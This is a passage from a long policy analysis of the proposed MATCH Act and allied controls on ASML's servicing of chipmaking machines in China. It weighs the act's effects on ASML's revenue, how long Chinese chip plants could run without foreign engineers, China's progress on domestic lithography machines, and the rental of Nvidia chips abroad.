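The members would also agree on the legal powers and staff that each country's agency needs, and Washington would then help allied legislatures enact them. Wolf's model is the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological weapons. It is the only one of the four main regimes with neither Russia nor China as a member, and he says this is why it has been able to add new items, such as peptide synthesisers, in recent years.

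Under a control agreed among allies, repairs by an ASML engineer at advanced Chinese plants would require a Dutch or European licence, and officials in The Hague would review the application. Japan could adopt a matching rule for Tokyo Electron. Such controls could cover labour without the United States claiming authority over other countries' engineers. In the EU, though, they would probably require amending Article 8 of the Dual-Use Regulation.

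Wolf would offer allies incentives such as lower trade barriers and better market access, and appoint a senior U.S. envoy to work on the subject full time. He also warns that no ally will agree to a control whose purpose is to help U.S. industry. The MATCH Act's sponsors argue that American companies are at a disadvantage, which may win votes in Congress but also gives Dutch ministers a reason to refuse such controls.

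Governments have the beginnings of such a group. Techzine's *Minister Sjoerdsma onderhandelt in VS over gevoelige wet voor ASML* reported in June that Washington had invited the Netherlands to join Pax Silica, a U.S.-led effort by Western countries, Japan and South Korea to dominate the chip supply chain. Pax Silica could serve as a forum for shared controls, but cooperating on supply chains gives governments no new licensing powers. Governments also may not believe they are setting the rules together in a group built around U.S. leadership.

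### What years of talks left open

Supporters of compulsion answer that allies have already had the chance to agree. When the Dutch government announced its first controls on DUV machines in March 2023, it did not say whether ASML could keep servicing the machines it had sold to China since 2014, which were worth more than €8 billion, according to Asia Financial's *Dutch Set to Curb Exports of Key Chipmaking Machines to China*. More than three years later, Dutch law still lets an engineer do most repairs by hand without a licence, and Chinese plants have more than doubled their stock of machines in the meantime.

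Supporters can also cite a case in which pressure seems to have worked. In October 2023 the United States began restricting ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i lithography machines on the ground that they contained some American parts. Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for sovereignty, and ASML had to deal with two licensing systems. In September 2024 the Netherlands began requiring its own licences for both models, and its new rules copied the U.S. wording on lithography, tportal reported.

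Reinette Klever, the minister at the time, gave a different reason. She told the Dutch broadcaster NOS (*Nederland past exportregels aan voor ASML, nu in lijn met VS*) that older machines could make more advanced chips than before and that she was acting for Dutch security. Both explanations may be true. The timing favours the supporters' account, since the Dutch changed their rules 11 months after Washington did. But the result was a licence issued by Dutch officials, which is what opponents of the MATCH Act say they want.

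*Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the pro-Trump newsletter Amuse on X, argues from the same episode that the president already has enough leverage and should be free to decide what to accept in return. It points to his first term, when the Dutch let a licence for an EUV machine lapse after U.S. officials showed them an intelligence assessment. It favours bargaining under pressure rather than among equals, but it concedes that a fixed deadline and a congressional test of equivalence could make a deal harder to reach.

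### How the EU could respond

If the act passes, the EU has two legal instruments that fit the situation, though neither fits it perfectly.

The EU's blocking statute, a 1996 regulation, forbids EU companies to comply with foreign laws listed in its annex. The European Commission can add a law to the annex, as it did with U.S. sanctions on Iran in 2018, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within two months. If the Commission listed the MATCH Act, it would be illegal for ASML to turn down a Chinese repair job on the grounds that BIS had refused a licence. BIS could then threaten to cut off the American components that ASML needs for machines it sells everywhere else.

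The statute lets a company ask the Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage its interests, and ASML would almost certainly ask. ASML could also stop the work for commercial reasons. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a company may end a contract without explanation, but must prove that it was not obeying a listed law if the evidence suggests it was. The statute would give ASML more legal trouble than protection. China has a comparable decree, and Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament in June that China plans to use it to list foreign organisations that help implement extraterritorial laws. He has since said that his talks with Chinese ministers did not suggest they would retaliate against the Netherlands.

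The EU's anti-coercion instrument, a 2023 regulation, applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. The MATCH Act closely fits this description because it sets allies a deadline to change their export rules or face U.S. restrictions on their companies. Washington would reply that it is protecting its security, and the regulation requires the EU to consider whether the other country has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern.

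The Commission normally has up to four months to examine the case. The Council then has about two months to decide whether coercion exists, by a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 governments representing 65% of the EU's population. The Commission must then try to negotiate before adopting countermeasures such as tariffs or limits on exports, investment and public contracts. The examination and the Council's decision alone could take longer than the 150 days the bill gives allies, but the EU can start the process in response to a threat, without waiting for Commerce to act.

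Countermeasures would be expensive. A week before the ministers met, Washington had proposed new tariffs on 14 economies including the EU, and Šefčovič was still trying to lower the duties on about €22 billion of European exports. American chipmakers depend on ASML's machines, but restricting exports of those machines to the United States would cost ASML sales there to protect its sales in China. Jetten would not say whether he would use that leverage, only that the Netherlands must prepare for everything.

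Sjoerdsma pointed to an easier option after the 30 November meeting, when he said the U.S. administration could choose not to implement the act. The negotiators' reported decision to require licences for servicing instead of banning it would make that simpler.

### What would show which side is right

The Dutch government could provide some of the most useful evidence on whether the existing controls work by showing Congress how often it has refused licences for parts and machines bound for advanced Chinese plants, and where those plants got the machines they now use. Jetten's claim that the bill is unnecessary would be stronger if refusals were frequent and most of the machines were delivered before the controls began, and weaker if the government had regularly approved licences for plants already known to make advanced chips.

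It is easier to observe whether allies will close the servicing gap without a threat. A Dutch proposal to license repair work at advanced plants, coordinated with Japan, would be strong evidence for Wolf's approach, but only if it came before Washington imposed a deadline or after the bill had failed. The same proposal on day 140 would support the approach of the bill's sponsors.

Even if allies formally agreed to the act's terms, that would not prove that compulsion works. An ally could adopt the required rules and then grant most license applications, or stop sharing the customer information that BIS needs to find diverted machines. A better measure is how many service visits and replacement parts reach the advanced plants a year later, and whether allied governments are still willing to share that information with Washington.

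## The case that service controls cost more than they gain

Some opponents of the MATCH Act would reject it even if every ally willingly adopted the same rules. Toolmakers doubt that withholding repairs makes the United States and its allies safer. They argue that lost sales weaken the companies whose technical lead matters most, and that Chinese plants cut off from foreign suppliers will help Chinese toolmakers catch up. A related argument is that renting Nvidia's chips in Malaysia keeps Chinese developers dependent on them, and that developers who lose this access will turn to Huawei.

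These claims need separate tests. Losing Chinese business might do ASML little harm, for example, and still help its Chinese rivals.

### What toolmakers earn in China

ASML's sales to China have swung widely since the controls began. China's share of its revenue rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, according to Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026). Chinese chipmakers were stocking up before the Dutch and Japanese controls took full effect, according to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, a Biden-era study.

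China's share of ASML's sales has since fallen, but mainly because ASML now sells much more to everyone else. In the table, the 2024 and 2025 figures come from the company's annual report, ASML (2025). The 2026 row uses ASML's October forecast, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*. Sales in China are total sales multiplied by China's share.

| Year | Total sales | China's share | Sales in China | Service sales worldwide |
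|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | €28.3 billion | 36.1% | €10.2 billion | €6.5 billion |
| 2025 | €32.7 billion | 29.1% | €9.5 billion | €8.2 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | €44–45 billion | about 20% | about €9 billion | €8.5 billion by September |

Service sales include upgrades as well as maintenance. The 2026 figure is the sum of the first two quarters, from ASML (2026), and the third, from Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Reports differ on the 20% forecast, which Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026) describes as a share of machine sales only.

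ASML's published figures suggest it earned about €1.4 billion from servicing and upgrades in China in 2025, roughly a sixth of its service business. Chinese customers accounted for 33% of its machine sales that year, according to Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing*, or about €8.1 billion, and the estimate is what remains of its €9.5 billion in total sales in China. It is slightly above the usual estimate of $1 billion to $1.5 billion, which IO+ relays. A control limited to advanced Chinese plants would cost ASML less, because the €1.4 billion also covers older plants.

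Other toolmakers may depend more on China, which accounted for about half of Japanese toolmakers' sales in Allen and Goldston's 2024 figures. In December 2022, ASML's then chief executive, Peter Wennink, said China accounted for 25% and sometimes more than 30% of U.S. toolmakers' sales, compared with 15% of ASML's, according to the Russian news site Rambler. He was complaining that the Dutch had already given up more than the Americans, and his figures predate most of the controls' effects.

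### Would the losses weaken ASML?

JPMorgan analysts estimated in November 2026 that the MATCH Act could leave ASML's 2028 revenue about 10% below plan, according to Nieuws.nl's *Analisten*. In their worst case, ASML would lose half its revenue from maintaining advanced machines in China. They also thought about a third of Chinese demand for advanced equipment could disappear.

Such losses would weaken ASML's technical lead only if they made the company cut its research, and its accounts suggest that it could avoid this. At ASML's 2025 service margin, losing the whole €1.4 billion would cut gross profit by about €0.7 billion. At its recent margins, losing 10% of the sales it expects in 2026 would cut gross profit by about €2.5 billion. ASML's *Financial performance* shows that the company spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025 and returned €8.5 billion to shareholders.

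ASML also expects demand for its machines to exceed its production capacity in 2027 and 2028, so it could use some of the capacity that now serves China to supply other customers. This would not work for every type of machine, because demand for ASML's older types was weak outside China in 2025, and a factory cannot simply switch from those to the EUV machines that Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers want.

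In April 2024, Wennink himself said that service limits would not significantly affect ASML's finances from 2025 to 2030 because they concerned only a limited number of Chinese plants, according to Asia Financial's *ASML Will Not Service Some China Equipment, Outgoing CEO Hints*. The MATCH Act would go further than those limits.

The revenue argument is stronger for Japanese companies that rely on China for half their sales, and probably for some U.S. ones. CSIS warned that losing Chinese customers could reduce the research budgets of U.S. chip and equipment companies. But U.S. policy doesn't cause all of that loss. In May 2023, China barred operators of key infrastructure from buying chips from the U.S. memory maker Micron. John Moolenaar, a sponsor of the MATCH Act, told the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing would eventually use ASML's machines to build its own industry and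 push ASML out. If he is right, the controls mostly bring forward a loss that ASML would suffer anyway.

A service ban would lose toolmakers both revenue and contact with their customers. An engineer who visits a plant can see which machines it runs and roughly what it makes, and a supplier that still has something to offer can ask questions. ASML warns in its annual report that customers may service more machines themselves or hire other companies to do it, and a ban would give them a strong reason to. But Egan and Nie point out that contact also teaches the plant's staff, and it helps Western governments only if toolmakers share what they see.

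### Would Chinese machines arrive sooner?

ASML's main public argument is that denying China its machines would speed up Chinese rivals. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters on 14 October 2026 that limiting immersion technology "might slow down China, but it's not going to stop" the country from building its own equipment, The Vanguard USA reported. He also said the technology is eleven years old and that China already imports large numbers of 3- and 4-nanometre chips, according to Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod*. He thought the act could lead Chinese companies to copy Western technology illegally sooner.

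The same day, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors that the likelihood of major Chinese competition was "still pretty low". He said losing access to ASML's tools would give Chinese companies "a lot more motivation", but they would still have a very long way to go. This weakens the case against the controls, because if China remains many years from a good machine even with the extra motivation, withholding ASML's machines could hold back its advanced chip production for a long time.

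Whether that is worth it depends on when Chinese toolmakers would catch up, with and without denial. Suppose they would match ASML's immersion machines in 2034 if Chinese plants could keep buying and servicing foreign ones, and in 2031 if they could not. ASML would then lose three years of sales, and Washington three years of leverage. In return, Chinese plants would make fewer advanced chips until 2031. A government that expects the next five years to decide who leads in AI would accept that trade, while one more worried about the 2030s might not. The toolmakers' argument holds only if denial brings the Chinese machines forward by a lot or Chinese plants lose little output in the meantime. How much output they lose depends on how well they can run foreign machines without help.

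Supporters of controls reply that China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the controls. Beijing set up its main chip investment fund, the Big Fund, in September 2014, five years before Washington cut Huawei off from U.S. suppliers and eight years before the October 2022 rules. China was also encouraging domestic buyers to avoid U.S. chips long before then.

This shows that the controls did not create the drive, but they could still have strengthened it. Subsidies can pay for a Chinese machine, but a chipmaker has little reason to risk its production on one while it can buy a better machine from ASML. IO+ reports that Chinese chipmakers spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, even though the state was already funding alternatives. If chipmakers can no longer rely on ASML, Chinese toolmakers gain customers who have to make do with their machines and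 help improve them. Subsidies alone could not easily secure such customers.

China's recent plans to build its own DUV machines do not show which effect is larger. The Russian technology site CNews, citing The Information, reported that a Chinese effort aims to build five DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT as the first buyers. The effort reached this stage while ASML was still servicing machines in China, so a new service ban cannot explain that progress. The sales controls of 2023 and 2024 came earlier and may have contributed.

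Either way, the numbers are small compared with the 45 immersion machines ASML sold worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Such plans can also slip. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which is taking part in the new effort, announced in 2023 that it would soon deliver a machine for 28-nanometre chips. A Chinese industry analyst quoted in Global Times' *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* expects domestic machines to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030.

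A better test would be whether Chinese chipmakers buy domestic machines for production lines on which they could still use ASML's. If they do, Chinese suppliers are catching up without the help of a ban, and the toolmakers' warning is much weaker. The warning is more credible if chipmakers buy domestic machines only where ASML cannot sell.

A ban on servicing would probably affect spare parts and repair skills before it affected whole machines. Critics quoted by IO+ say Chinese chipmakers could take apart, modify and copy the machines they already have. They could do this now, but a plant that relies on ASML for repairs has more to lose by doing so. Parts such as pumps and seals are far easier to copy than a lithography lens, so Chinese suppliers might soon replace the simplest part of ASML's service business but take much longer to replace the rest.

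### Do rentals keep Chinese developers dependent?

A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia writes its software for those chips and helps pay for them. It also leaves the data centre with records that U.S. officials might be able to obtain. If the company loses access, it has good reason to adapt its software to Huawei's Ascend chips, and the records stop. BIS used similar reasoning about U.S. leadership in AI when it made H200 licences easier to get in January 2026.

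The argument assumes that Huawei can supply the customers Nvidia loses. Chinese plants make Ascend chips on DUV machines by exposing each wafer several times, which costs more and produces fewer working chips. Huawei's output therefore depends on machines whose servicing the MATCH Act would restrict. If controls on that servicing work, developers who lose their chip rentals will compete for a limited supply of Huawei chips. If Chinese plants keep expanding with foreign help, blocking rentals mostly gives Huawei more customers. Since 19 November 2026, Washington has restricted large rentals while ASML has still been able to service the plants, so it currently risks the second outcome.

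Rentals are also less visible than proponents of this argument assume. Many data-centre operators in Southeast Asia are not U.S. companies, and a Chinese developer can rent through an intermediary. The Remote Access Rule may improve visibility, because operators that want licences have to tell BIS who their customers are. But operators will apply only if BIS approves enough applications to make it worthwhile.

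Beijing also limits how long this dependence can last by encouraging domestic companies to replace U.S. chips, whether or not Washington lets them rent those chips. Rentals may delay individual companies' switch to Huawei, but they are unlikely to prevent it. How long they could delay it depends partly on how much computing power Chinese companies rent.

### Objections to the Remote Access Rule

The public comment period on the Remote Access Rule runs into January 2027, so the industry has yet to make much of its case. Lawyers who advise chip suppliers and data centres have already described many of the practical problems.

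The biggest burden is how much sellers and data centres must find out about their customers. National Law Review describes a 132-page rule that obliges chip sellers to know their customers' customers. The rule requires sellers and data centres to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in China and other embargoed countries, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). If a Shanghai fund owns 2% of a Singapore software company, the stake does not make the company Chinese under the licence test, but the data centre still has to find out about it. An operator with no Chinese tenants has to make the same checks to show that it has none.

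Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) warns that an acceptable use can change after installation, so a data centre may also have to repeat its checks for as long as it owns the chips.

Operators in the five countries that BIS added to its licensing rules can also object to being judged partly on their governments' conduct. BIS will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A careful Malaysian operator could therefore suffer for its government's failings, while a nearby U.S.-owned competitor is exempt from this licence requirement.

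These objections concern the burden of the rule and do not show that it fails. An operator that rents 758 H100s to a single tenant, the number needed to cross the threshold, has signed a large contract and can reasonably be expected to know who the tenant is. The burden is harder to justify for small tenants and for resellers, whose customers the operator may never meet. BIS could reduce it while keeping the control, for example by ignoring minority shareholdings below a set size and letting operators rely on resellers' signed statements unless they have reason to doubt them.

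### China's response

China's Ministry of Commerce warned in April 2026 that the MATCH Act would seriously disrupt the international trade order and destabilise chip supply chains. The ministry promised to take "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times.

That month Beijing also issued regulations that let it freeze the assets of foreign companies, fine them and restrict their trade if they help to apply foreign laws it considers improperly extraterritorial, Zhang reports. If ASML refused to repair a machine at SMIC because BIS had denied it a licence, it could face these penalties in China, but doing the repair would break U.S. law. ASML already warns of "conflicting regulations and legal liabilities" in its annual report.

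Retaliation could affect ASML's €9 billion of sales in China, not just the €1.4 billion in service revenue. In July 2023 Beijing also began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. IO+ reports that observers expect further limits on raw materials if the act passes.

Chinese commentators also say that the act would speed up China's own industry, yet Beijing is trying to stop it. Jian Junbo of Fudan University, one of the academics Ma quotes, expects restrictions to accelerate Chinese research. He also says that a service ban could leave Chinese customers unable to operate equipment they have already paid for. Both could be true, with plants losing production first and Chinese toolmakers gaining later. Beijing's opposition suggests that it takes the early losses seriously.

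## Can Chinese chip plants do without foreign engineers?

No government has yet imposed a complete ban on ASML servicing its machines in China. Forecasts of the effects of such a ban are therefore based on how the machines work, the partial U.S. withdrawal of October 2022, and the opinions of experts who usually go unnamed.

### What keeps a lithography machine running

According to a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, the two stages in an immersion lithography machine carry about 330 wafers an hour under the lens and must position them with an error of less than a nanometre. Lasers degrade, moving parts wear, and small changes in temperature shift the pattern.

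Engineers who are always on site do most of the upkeep. According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' plants to calibrate machines, replace parts and do preventive maintenance. ASML has roughly 10,000 such engineers worldwide, who work twelve-hour shifts day and night (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026, *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*).

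The most frequent job is calibration, in which engineers measure how far the machine has drifted and correct it. They also top up gases and replace the excimer laser, which produces the light, when it wears out. The maker issues software updates, and specialists elsewhere can log in and read the machine's data if the staff on site cannot trace a fault.

The machine also needs specialised maintenance, though less often, and ASML may send engineers from abroad to do it. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) gives an interval of about six months, citing one unnamed expert. It adds that only ASML can do this work and that a machine maintained this way may last 30 years. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) gives the same interval. Both think tanks want to restrict servicing.

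Without this work, a failed laser stops the machine, while drift lets it keep running but worsens overlay, the alignment between layers, and so reduces the share of chips that work. Advanced chips are affected first. According to the American Enterprise Institute, a 7-nanometre processor goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and on a dozen or so critical layers an immersion machine must expose the wafer two to four times. Each exposure has to line up with the last, so an error that an older chip would tolerate can ruin a 7-nanometre one.

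A plant could move a machine that is losing accuracy to easier layers or older products. This helps the case made by supporters of service controls, because poorly maintained machines would become unable to make AI chips well before they stopped printing altogether.

### The withdrawal of October 2022

The closest thing to a test came when BIS barred U.S. companies and citizens from supporting advanced Chinese plants without a licence. Lam Research and KLA suspended support for machines at the memory-chip maker YMTC that month, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers, according to press reports at the time.

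Besides repairs, Chinese plants lost U.S. toolmakers' help with planning facilities, installing equipment and solving production problems, according to Allen's (2025) testimony to a U.S. Senate subcommittee, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. Industry sources told Allen that some suppliers had also done contract research on advanced processes with Chinese clients. U.S. companies may still offer this help to plants that make older chips, and Allen suspects that some Chinese firms have lied to get advice for advanced production.

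The three main Chinese chipmakers fared differently:

- **YMTC** probably suffered most. Allen says U.S. controls meaningfully reversed China's progress in NAND memory, though he leaves open how long the setback will last. But YMTC kept producing. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* still counts it as one of China's two dominant memory makers and warns that an abrupt loss of ASML's machines or servicing would degrade its capacity and add to pressure on memory prices.
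- **CXMT** hardly took part in the experiment. It was still off the Entity List in September 2025 and could buy U.S. tools, according to the Congressional Research Service, and it had reportedly recalculated the features of its chips so that they fell below the October 2022 thresholds. If South Korean prosecutors are right, it also had Samsung's process data.
- **SMIC** was already selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022. Allen describes it as stuck at that level since, and the American Enterprise Institute reports that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. The lack of EUV machines explains this at least as well as the lack of American engineers.

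YMTC had also prepared before any significant U.S. control applied to it. In 2019, the company and its suppliers put more than 800 people to work full time on replacing American equipment, according to a Nikkei Asia report that Allen cites. BIS added YMTC to the Entity List two months after the engineers left, so it is hard to separate the effects of losing service from those of losing parts and new tools.

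Chinese chipmakers could also keep buying foreign equipment. CNAS puts their purchases from the five largest U.S. and allied toolmakers at $38 billion in 2024, up 66% from 2022. Non-U.S. toolmakers' sales to restricted Chinese companies were only slightly lower in early 2025 than in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*. The committee also found that U.S. equipment barred to restricted companies could go to substitute companies that BIS had not yet restricted.

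The biggest limitation is that ASML stayed. No U.S. company makes immersion lithography machines, so the withdrawal mainly affected other equipment, such as the tools that etch wafers or deposit films on them. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese toolmakers are at or near the level that advanced production requires in etching and deposition, but not in lithography. The experiment therefore tested China's dependence on the machines it could most easily replace. It shows that an advanced plant can survive the departure of some suppliers, but provides little evidence on whether one could survive losing ASML.

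### How long would the machines last?

The published estimates of what would happen without service rest on little.

| Source | Prediction without service | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, December 2025 | Fleet significantly degraded in a year | One unnamed expert on the service interval |
| CNAS, April 2026 | China would struggle to keep its lithography machines running; no period given | Unnamed experts |
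| ChinaTalk | Tools inoperable within a year | Unnamed experts, whose view the article goes on to question |
| IO+, November 2026 | Yields degrade within 12–18 months | None given |

The American Enterprise Institute says the machines could run indefinitely if servicing continues, but it does not estimate how soon they would fail without servicing.

We cannot tell from a six-month service interval when a machine will break. Makers normally schedule maintenance to prevent failures, so a machine that misses two visits in a year is more likely to fail but may well still be printing. Nothing in the public record supports "inoperable within a year", which is a much stronger claim than "significantly degraded". The IO+ estimate is more plausible as a description of gradual decline, but it is an unsourced guess.

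Restricted ASML machines in China have provided a second, smaller test for some time. In 2024 ASML's then chief executive, Peter Wennink, said the company could still service a limited number of them, "but not with U.S. content", according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*. ASML's subsidiary Cymer, which makes light sources for its machines, is in California. If the machines are still running, the plants have presumably drawn on stocks or found laser parts elsewhere. Nobody has published how the plants have done.

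### Chinese engineers, foreign parts

A ban on foreign engineers would remove fewer people from Chinese chip plants than it might seem. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire their field engineers in China directly, and that subcontractors are common. Specialists fly in from the Netherlands or elsewhere for some jobs, but the engineers who maintain the machines day to day would still be in China if their employers left, and the chipmakers could hire them.

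Under a ban, some skills of the engineers already in China would become outdated. An ASML support engineer trains for close to a year, in Taiwan, the United States and Germany, before working unsupervised, according to Gilli and colleagues. Much of the job is also hard to write down. In one case they describe, an engineer prevented a breakdown by feeling a barely perceptible warp in a cooling hose. The engineers in China have this experience, but a ban would stop ASML from training their successors and from helping with unfamiliar faults.

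Parts are the harder problem. The laser in an ASML machine usually comes from Cymer or Gigaphoton, a Japanese company. ChinaTalk names Beijing RSLaser as a possible Chinese replacement and says unauthorised parts suppliers are rampant in the industry. TrendForce, a market-research firm, is more doubtful that independent repairers could fully replace the maker, because they lack its software, precision parts and process settings.

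Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* cites a Financial Times report that SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers have upgraded key subsystems of their immersion machines, partly with grey-market components, to improve overlay. This is the best evidence that Chinese plants could manage without foreign engineers, though ASML was still providing basic maintenance.

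However, Chinese engineers damaged an ASML machine while trying to reverse-engineer it and had to ask the company for help, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Damaged DUV Machine in Reverse-Engineering, Called ASML for Help* (2025). The story comes from unnamed sources cited in the magazine The National Interest, so it deserves little weight. But it fits the Asia Times columnist's warning about removing a wafer stage without factory calibration. Taking a stage from one machine to repair another is risky, though it is easy to do with a pump.

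### Former ASML engineers and the EUV prototype

China has also recruited people who know how to build the machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team of former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen by reverse-engineering ASML's. The team completed it in early 2025, and it filled nearly an entire factory floor, according to two people with knowledge of the project.

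The prototype produced EUV light but no working chips. Jacobs reports in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, an article on the technology site TechSpot, that the government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

Sources told Reuters that the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without the former ASML staff's intimate knowledge, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. About 100 recent graduates worked on reverse-engineering components. ASML has limited means of stopping former employees from joining such projects, because privacy laws restrict how far it can track them and it struggles to enforce contracts once they are in China.

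But hiring people could not supply everything the project needed. The team reportedly took parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand through intermediaries, including some from Nikon and Canon equipment. Gilli and colleagues add that no single person knows how to make a whole EUV machine work, because the knowledge is spread across ASML and its suppliers.

News in 2026 has not changed this picture much:

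- In June the U.S. Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected one of its EUV machines had reached China. ASML denied it, and by late July nobody had published any evidence, according to Gilli and colleagues.
- In August the Chinese prototype had still produced no chips, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.
- In October the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled an EUV light source with a claimed 90% local content. Its output was 15 watts, and it was three to five years from mass production, according to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. The gap with ASML was still wide, as Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, noted that month.

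Building a new kind of machine is much harder than maintaining an existing one. If former ASML engineers can get a prototype to produce EUV light, former ASML service staff can probably keep many older machines working for a while. But CNAS makes a fair point that China has few top lithography engineers, and a service ban would force it to choose between having them maintain old machines and having them develop new ones.

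### When Chinese machines could take over

A service ban would matter only until China could replace the machines that wore out. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses ASML's history to estimate in two ways how long that would take.

The first method starts from the group's judgement that the best Chinese immersion prototype of 2025 resembled ASML's machines of 2007. ASML needed another eight years to ship a model capable of 7-nanometre production, and its customer TSMC needed 11 to use immersion machines for such chips commercially. Adding eight and 11 years to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036. The second method counts 27 to 30 years, the time the whole industry needed, from Chinese milestones in 2002 and 2011, which gives 2032 to 2038. For EUV machines that make 5-nanometre chips commercially, the two methods give dates between 2037 and 2044.

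One company's history is weak evidence. China can copy solutions that ASML had to discover, and it has far more state money than ASML had. But Chinese chipmakers have so far made little use of domestic lithography machines in production, and that use would help improve the machines.

Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS expect Chinese immersion machines to reach high-volume manufacturing within two to five years but expect no viable Chinese EUV machine within ten, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. The immersion forecast may be compatible with the AI Futures Project's, because a factory can produce immersion machines in volume before any are accurate enough for 7-nanometre chips.

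China has started making its own immersion deep-ultraviolet lithography machines on a small scale. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, a Reuters report from July 2026, names the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned firm that has absorbed teams from two Chinese lithography developers. Its source expected the machines to need more testing and said they were far from matching ASML's. They would still give Chinese plants a fallback if foreign governments cut off servicing.

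### How much could a ban deny?

A ban would probably reduce Huawei's present output less than supporters hope, because that output needs only a small part of the fleet. The American Enterprise Institute calculates that an immersion machine of the type China buys can make at most 2.4 million exposures a year. If a 7-nanometre wafer takes about 100 exposures, allowing for the repeated layers, a machine running at a fifth of that maximum can process about 4,800 wafers a year.

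Huawei's reported target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies, the pieces of silicon at the centre of its AI chips. If a wafer holds 80 dies and only one in five works, Huawei would need 100,000 wafers, which would take the full use of about 21 machines. Chinese plants have several hundred of these machines, so they could keep the best ones for AI chips and take parts from the others.

This rough calculation ignores memory and packaging, which also limit Huawei's production, and assumes that Chinese engineers could keep 21 machines accurate enough. But it suggests that a ban would mainly limit growth in chip production. To make ten times as many AI chips at the same yield, China would need more than 200 machines in good condition, and falling yields would raise that number. Supporters of the MATCH Act worry most about this kind of expansion, so the ban would still serve their purpose.

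A ban could also affect older chips, since the plants that make them would give up machines and parts to protect AI production. Stockpiling does little to prevent this. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have bought enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, but those machines need servicing too.

If the House version of the act became law at the end of 2026, its deadline for allies would fall in mid-2027. By supporters' estimates, Chinese plants would feel the effects in 2028. If UBS's most optimistic date for China is right, domestic immersion machines would reach volume production that same year and reduce those effects almost immediately. If the AI Futures Project's dates are right, China would have no 7-nanometre replacement until 2032 at the earliest, and advanced production could stay constrained for four years or more.

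Licences for some of the work, or continued supplies of parts from companies outside the ban, would shorten or remove the ban's effect. A ban on labour alone would achieve very little.

### Records that would settle it

ASML could answer much of this from its service records. The most useful figures would be how often its Chinese machines break down, how many faults local staff fix without help from abroad, and how long the machines run between replacements of parts that only ASML or its suppliers can make. ASML has commercial reasons to keep this data secret, but it could share it with the Dutch and U.S. governments in confidence.

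The Dutch government may also have run an unannounced test. It was reported in 2024 to be planning to stop renewing some of ASML's licences for maintenance and spare parts, but it never confirmed this. The licences were due to expire at the end of that year and were thought to cover ASML's best immersion machines, according to *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (van Gerven, 2024). If the licences did lapse, some Chinese machines have now gone nearly two years without those parts, longer than any of the supporters' estimates.

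For other equipment, the evidence already exists inside YMTC's plants, which use both American machines that lost their makers' support in 2022 and Japanese machines that kept it. If the American machines have since broken down more often or produced fewer good wafers than the Japanese ones, the difference would be the most direct measure yet of how much a toolmaker's service matters. If most of the American machines still run normally after four years, supporters of service controls would need much better evidence that ASML's machines would fail within a year of losing service.

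## How much does rented computing power matter, and can it be policed?

Chinese AI developers that cannot get enough chips from Chinese plants can rent Nvidia chips abroad, and some of the largest do. Until November 2026, companies generally treated these rentals as lawful but published hardly anything about them. Most of what outsiders know comes from a few company documents and journalists' unnamed sources.

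### Known rentals

The best evidence concerns a data centre in Norway. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) uses a company filing to show that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, has access to those chips through the British cloud company Nscale. The customer on paper is Spring (SG), ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, which supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for a U.S. stock-market listing did not mention ByteDance, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

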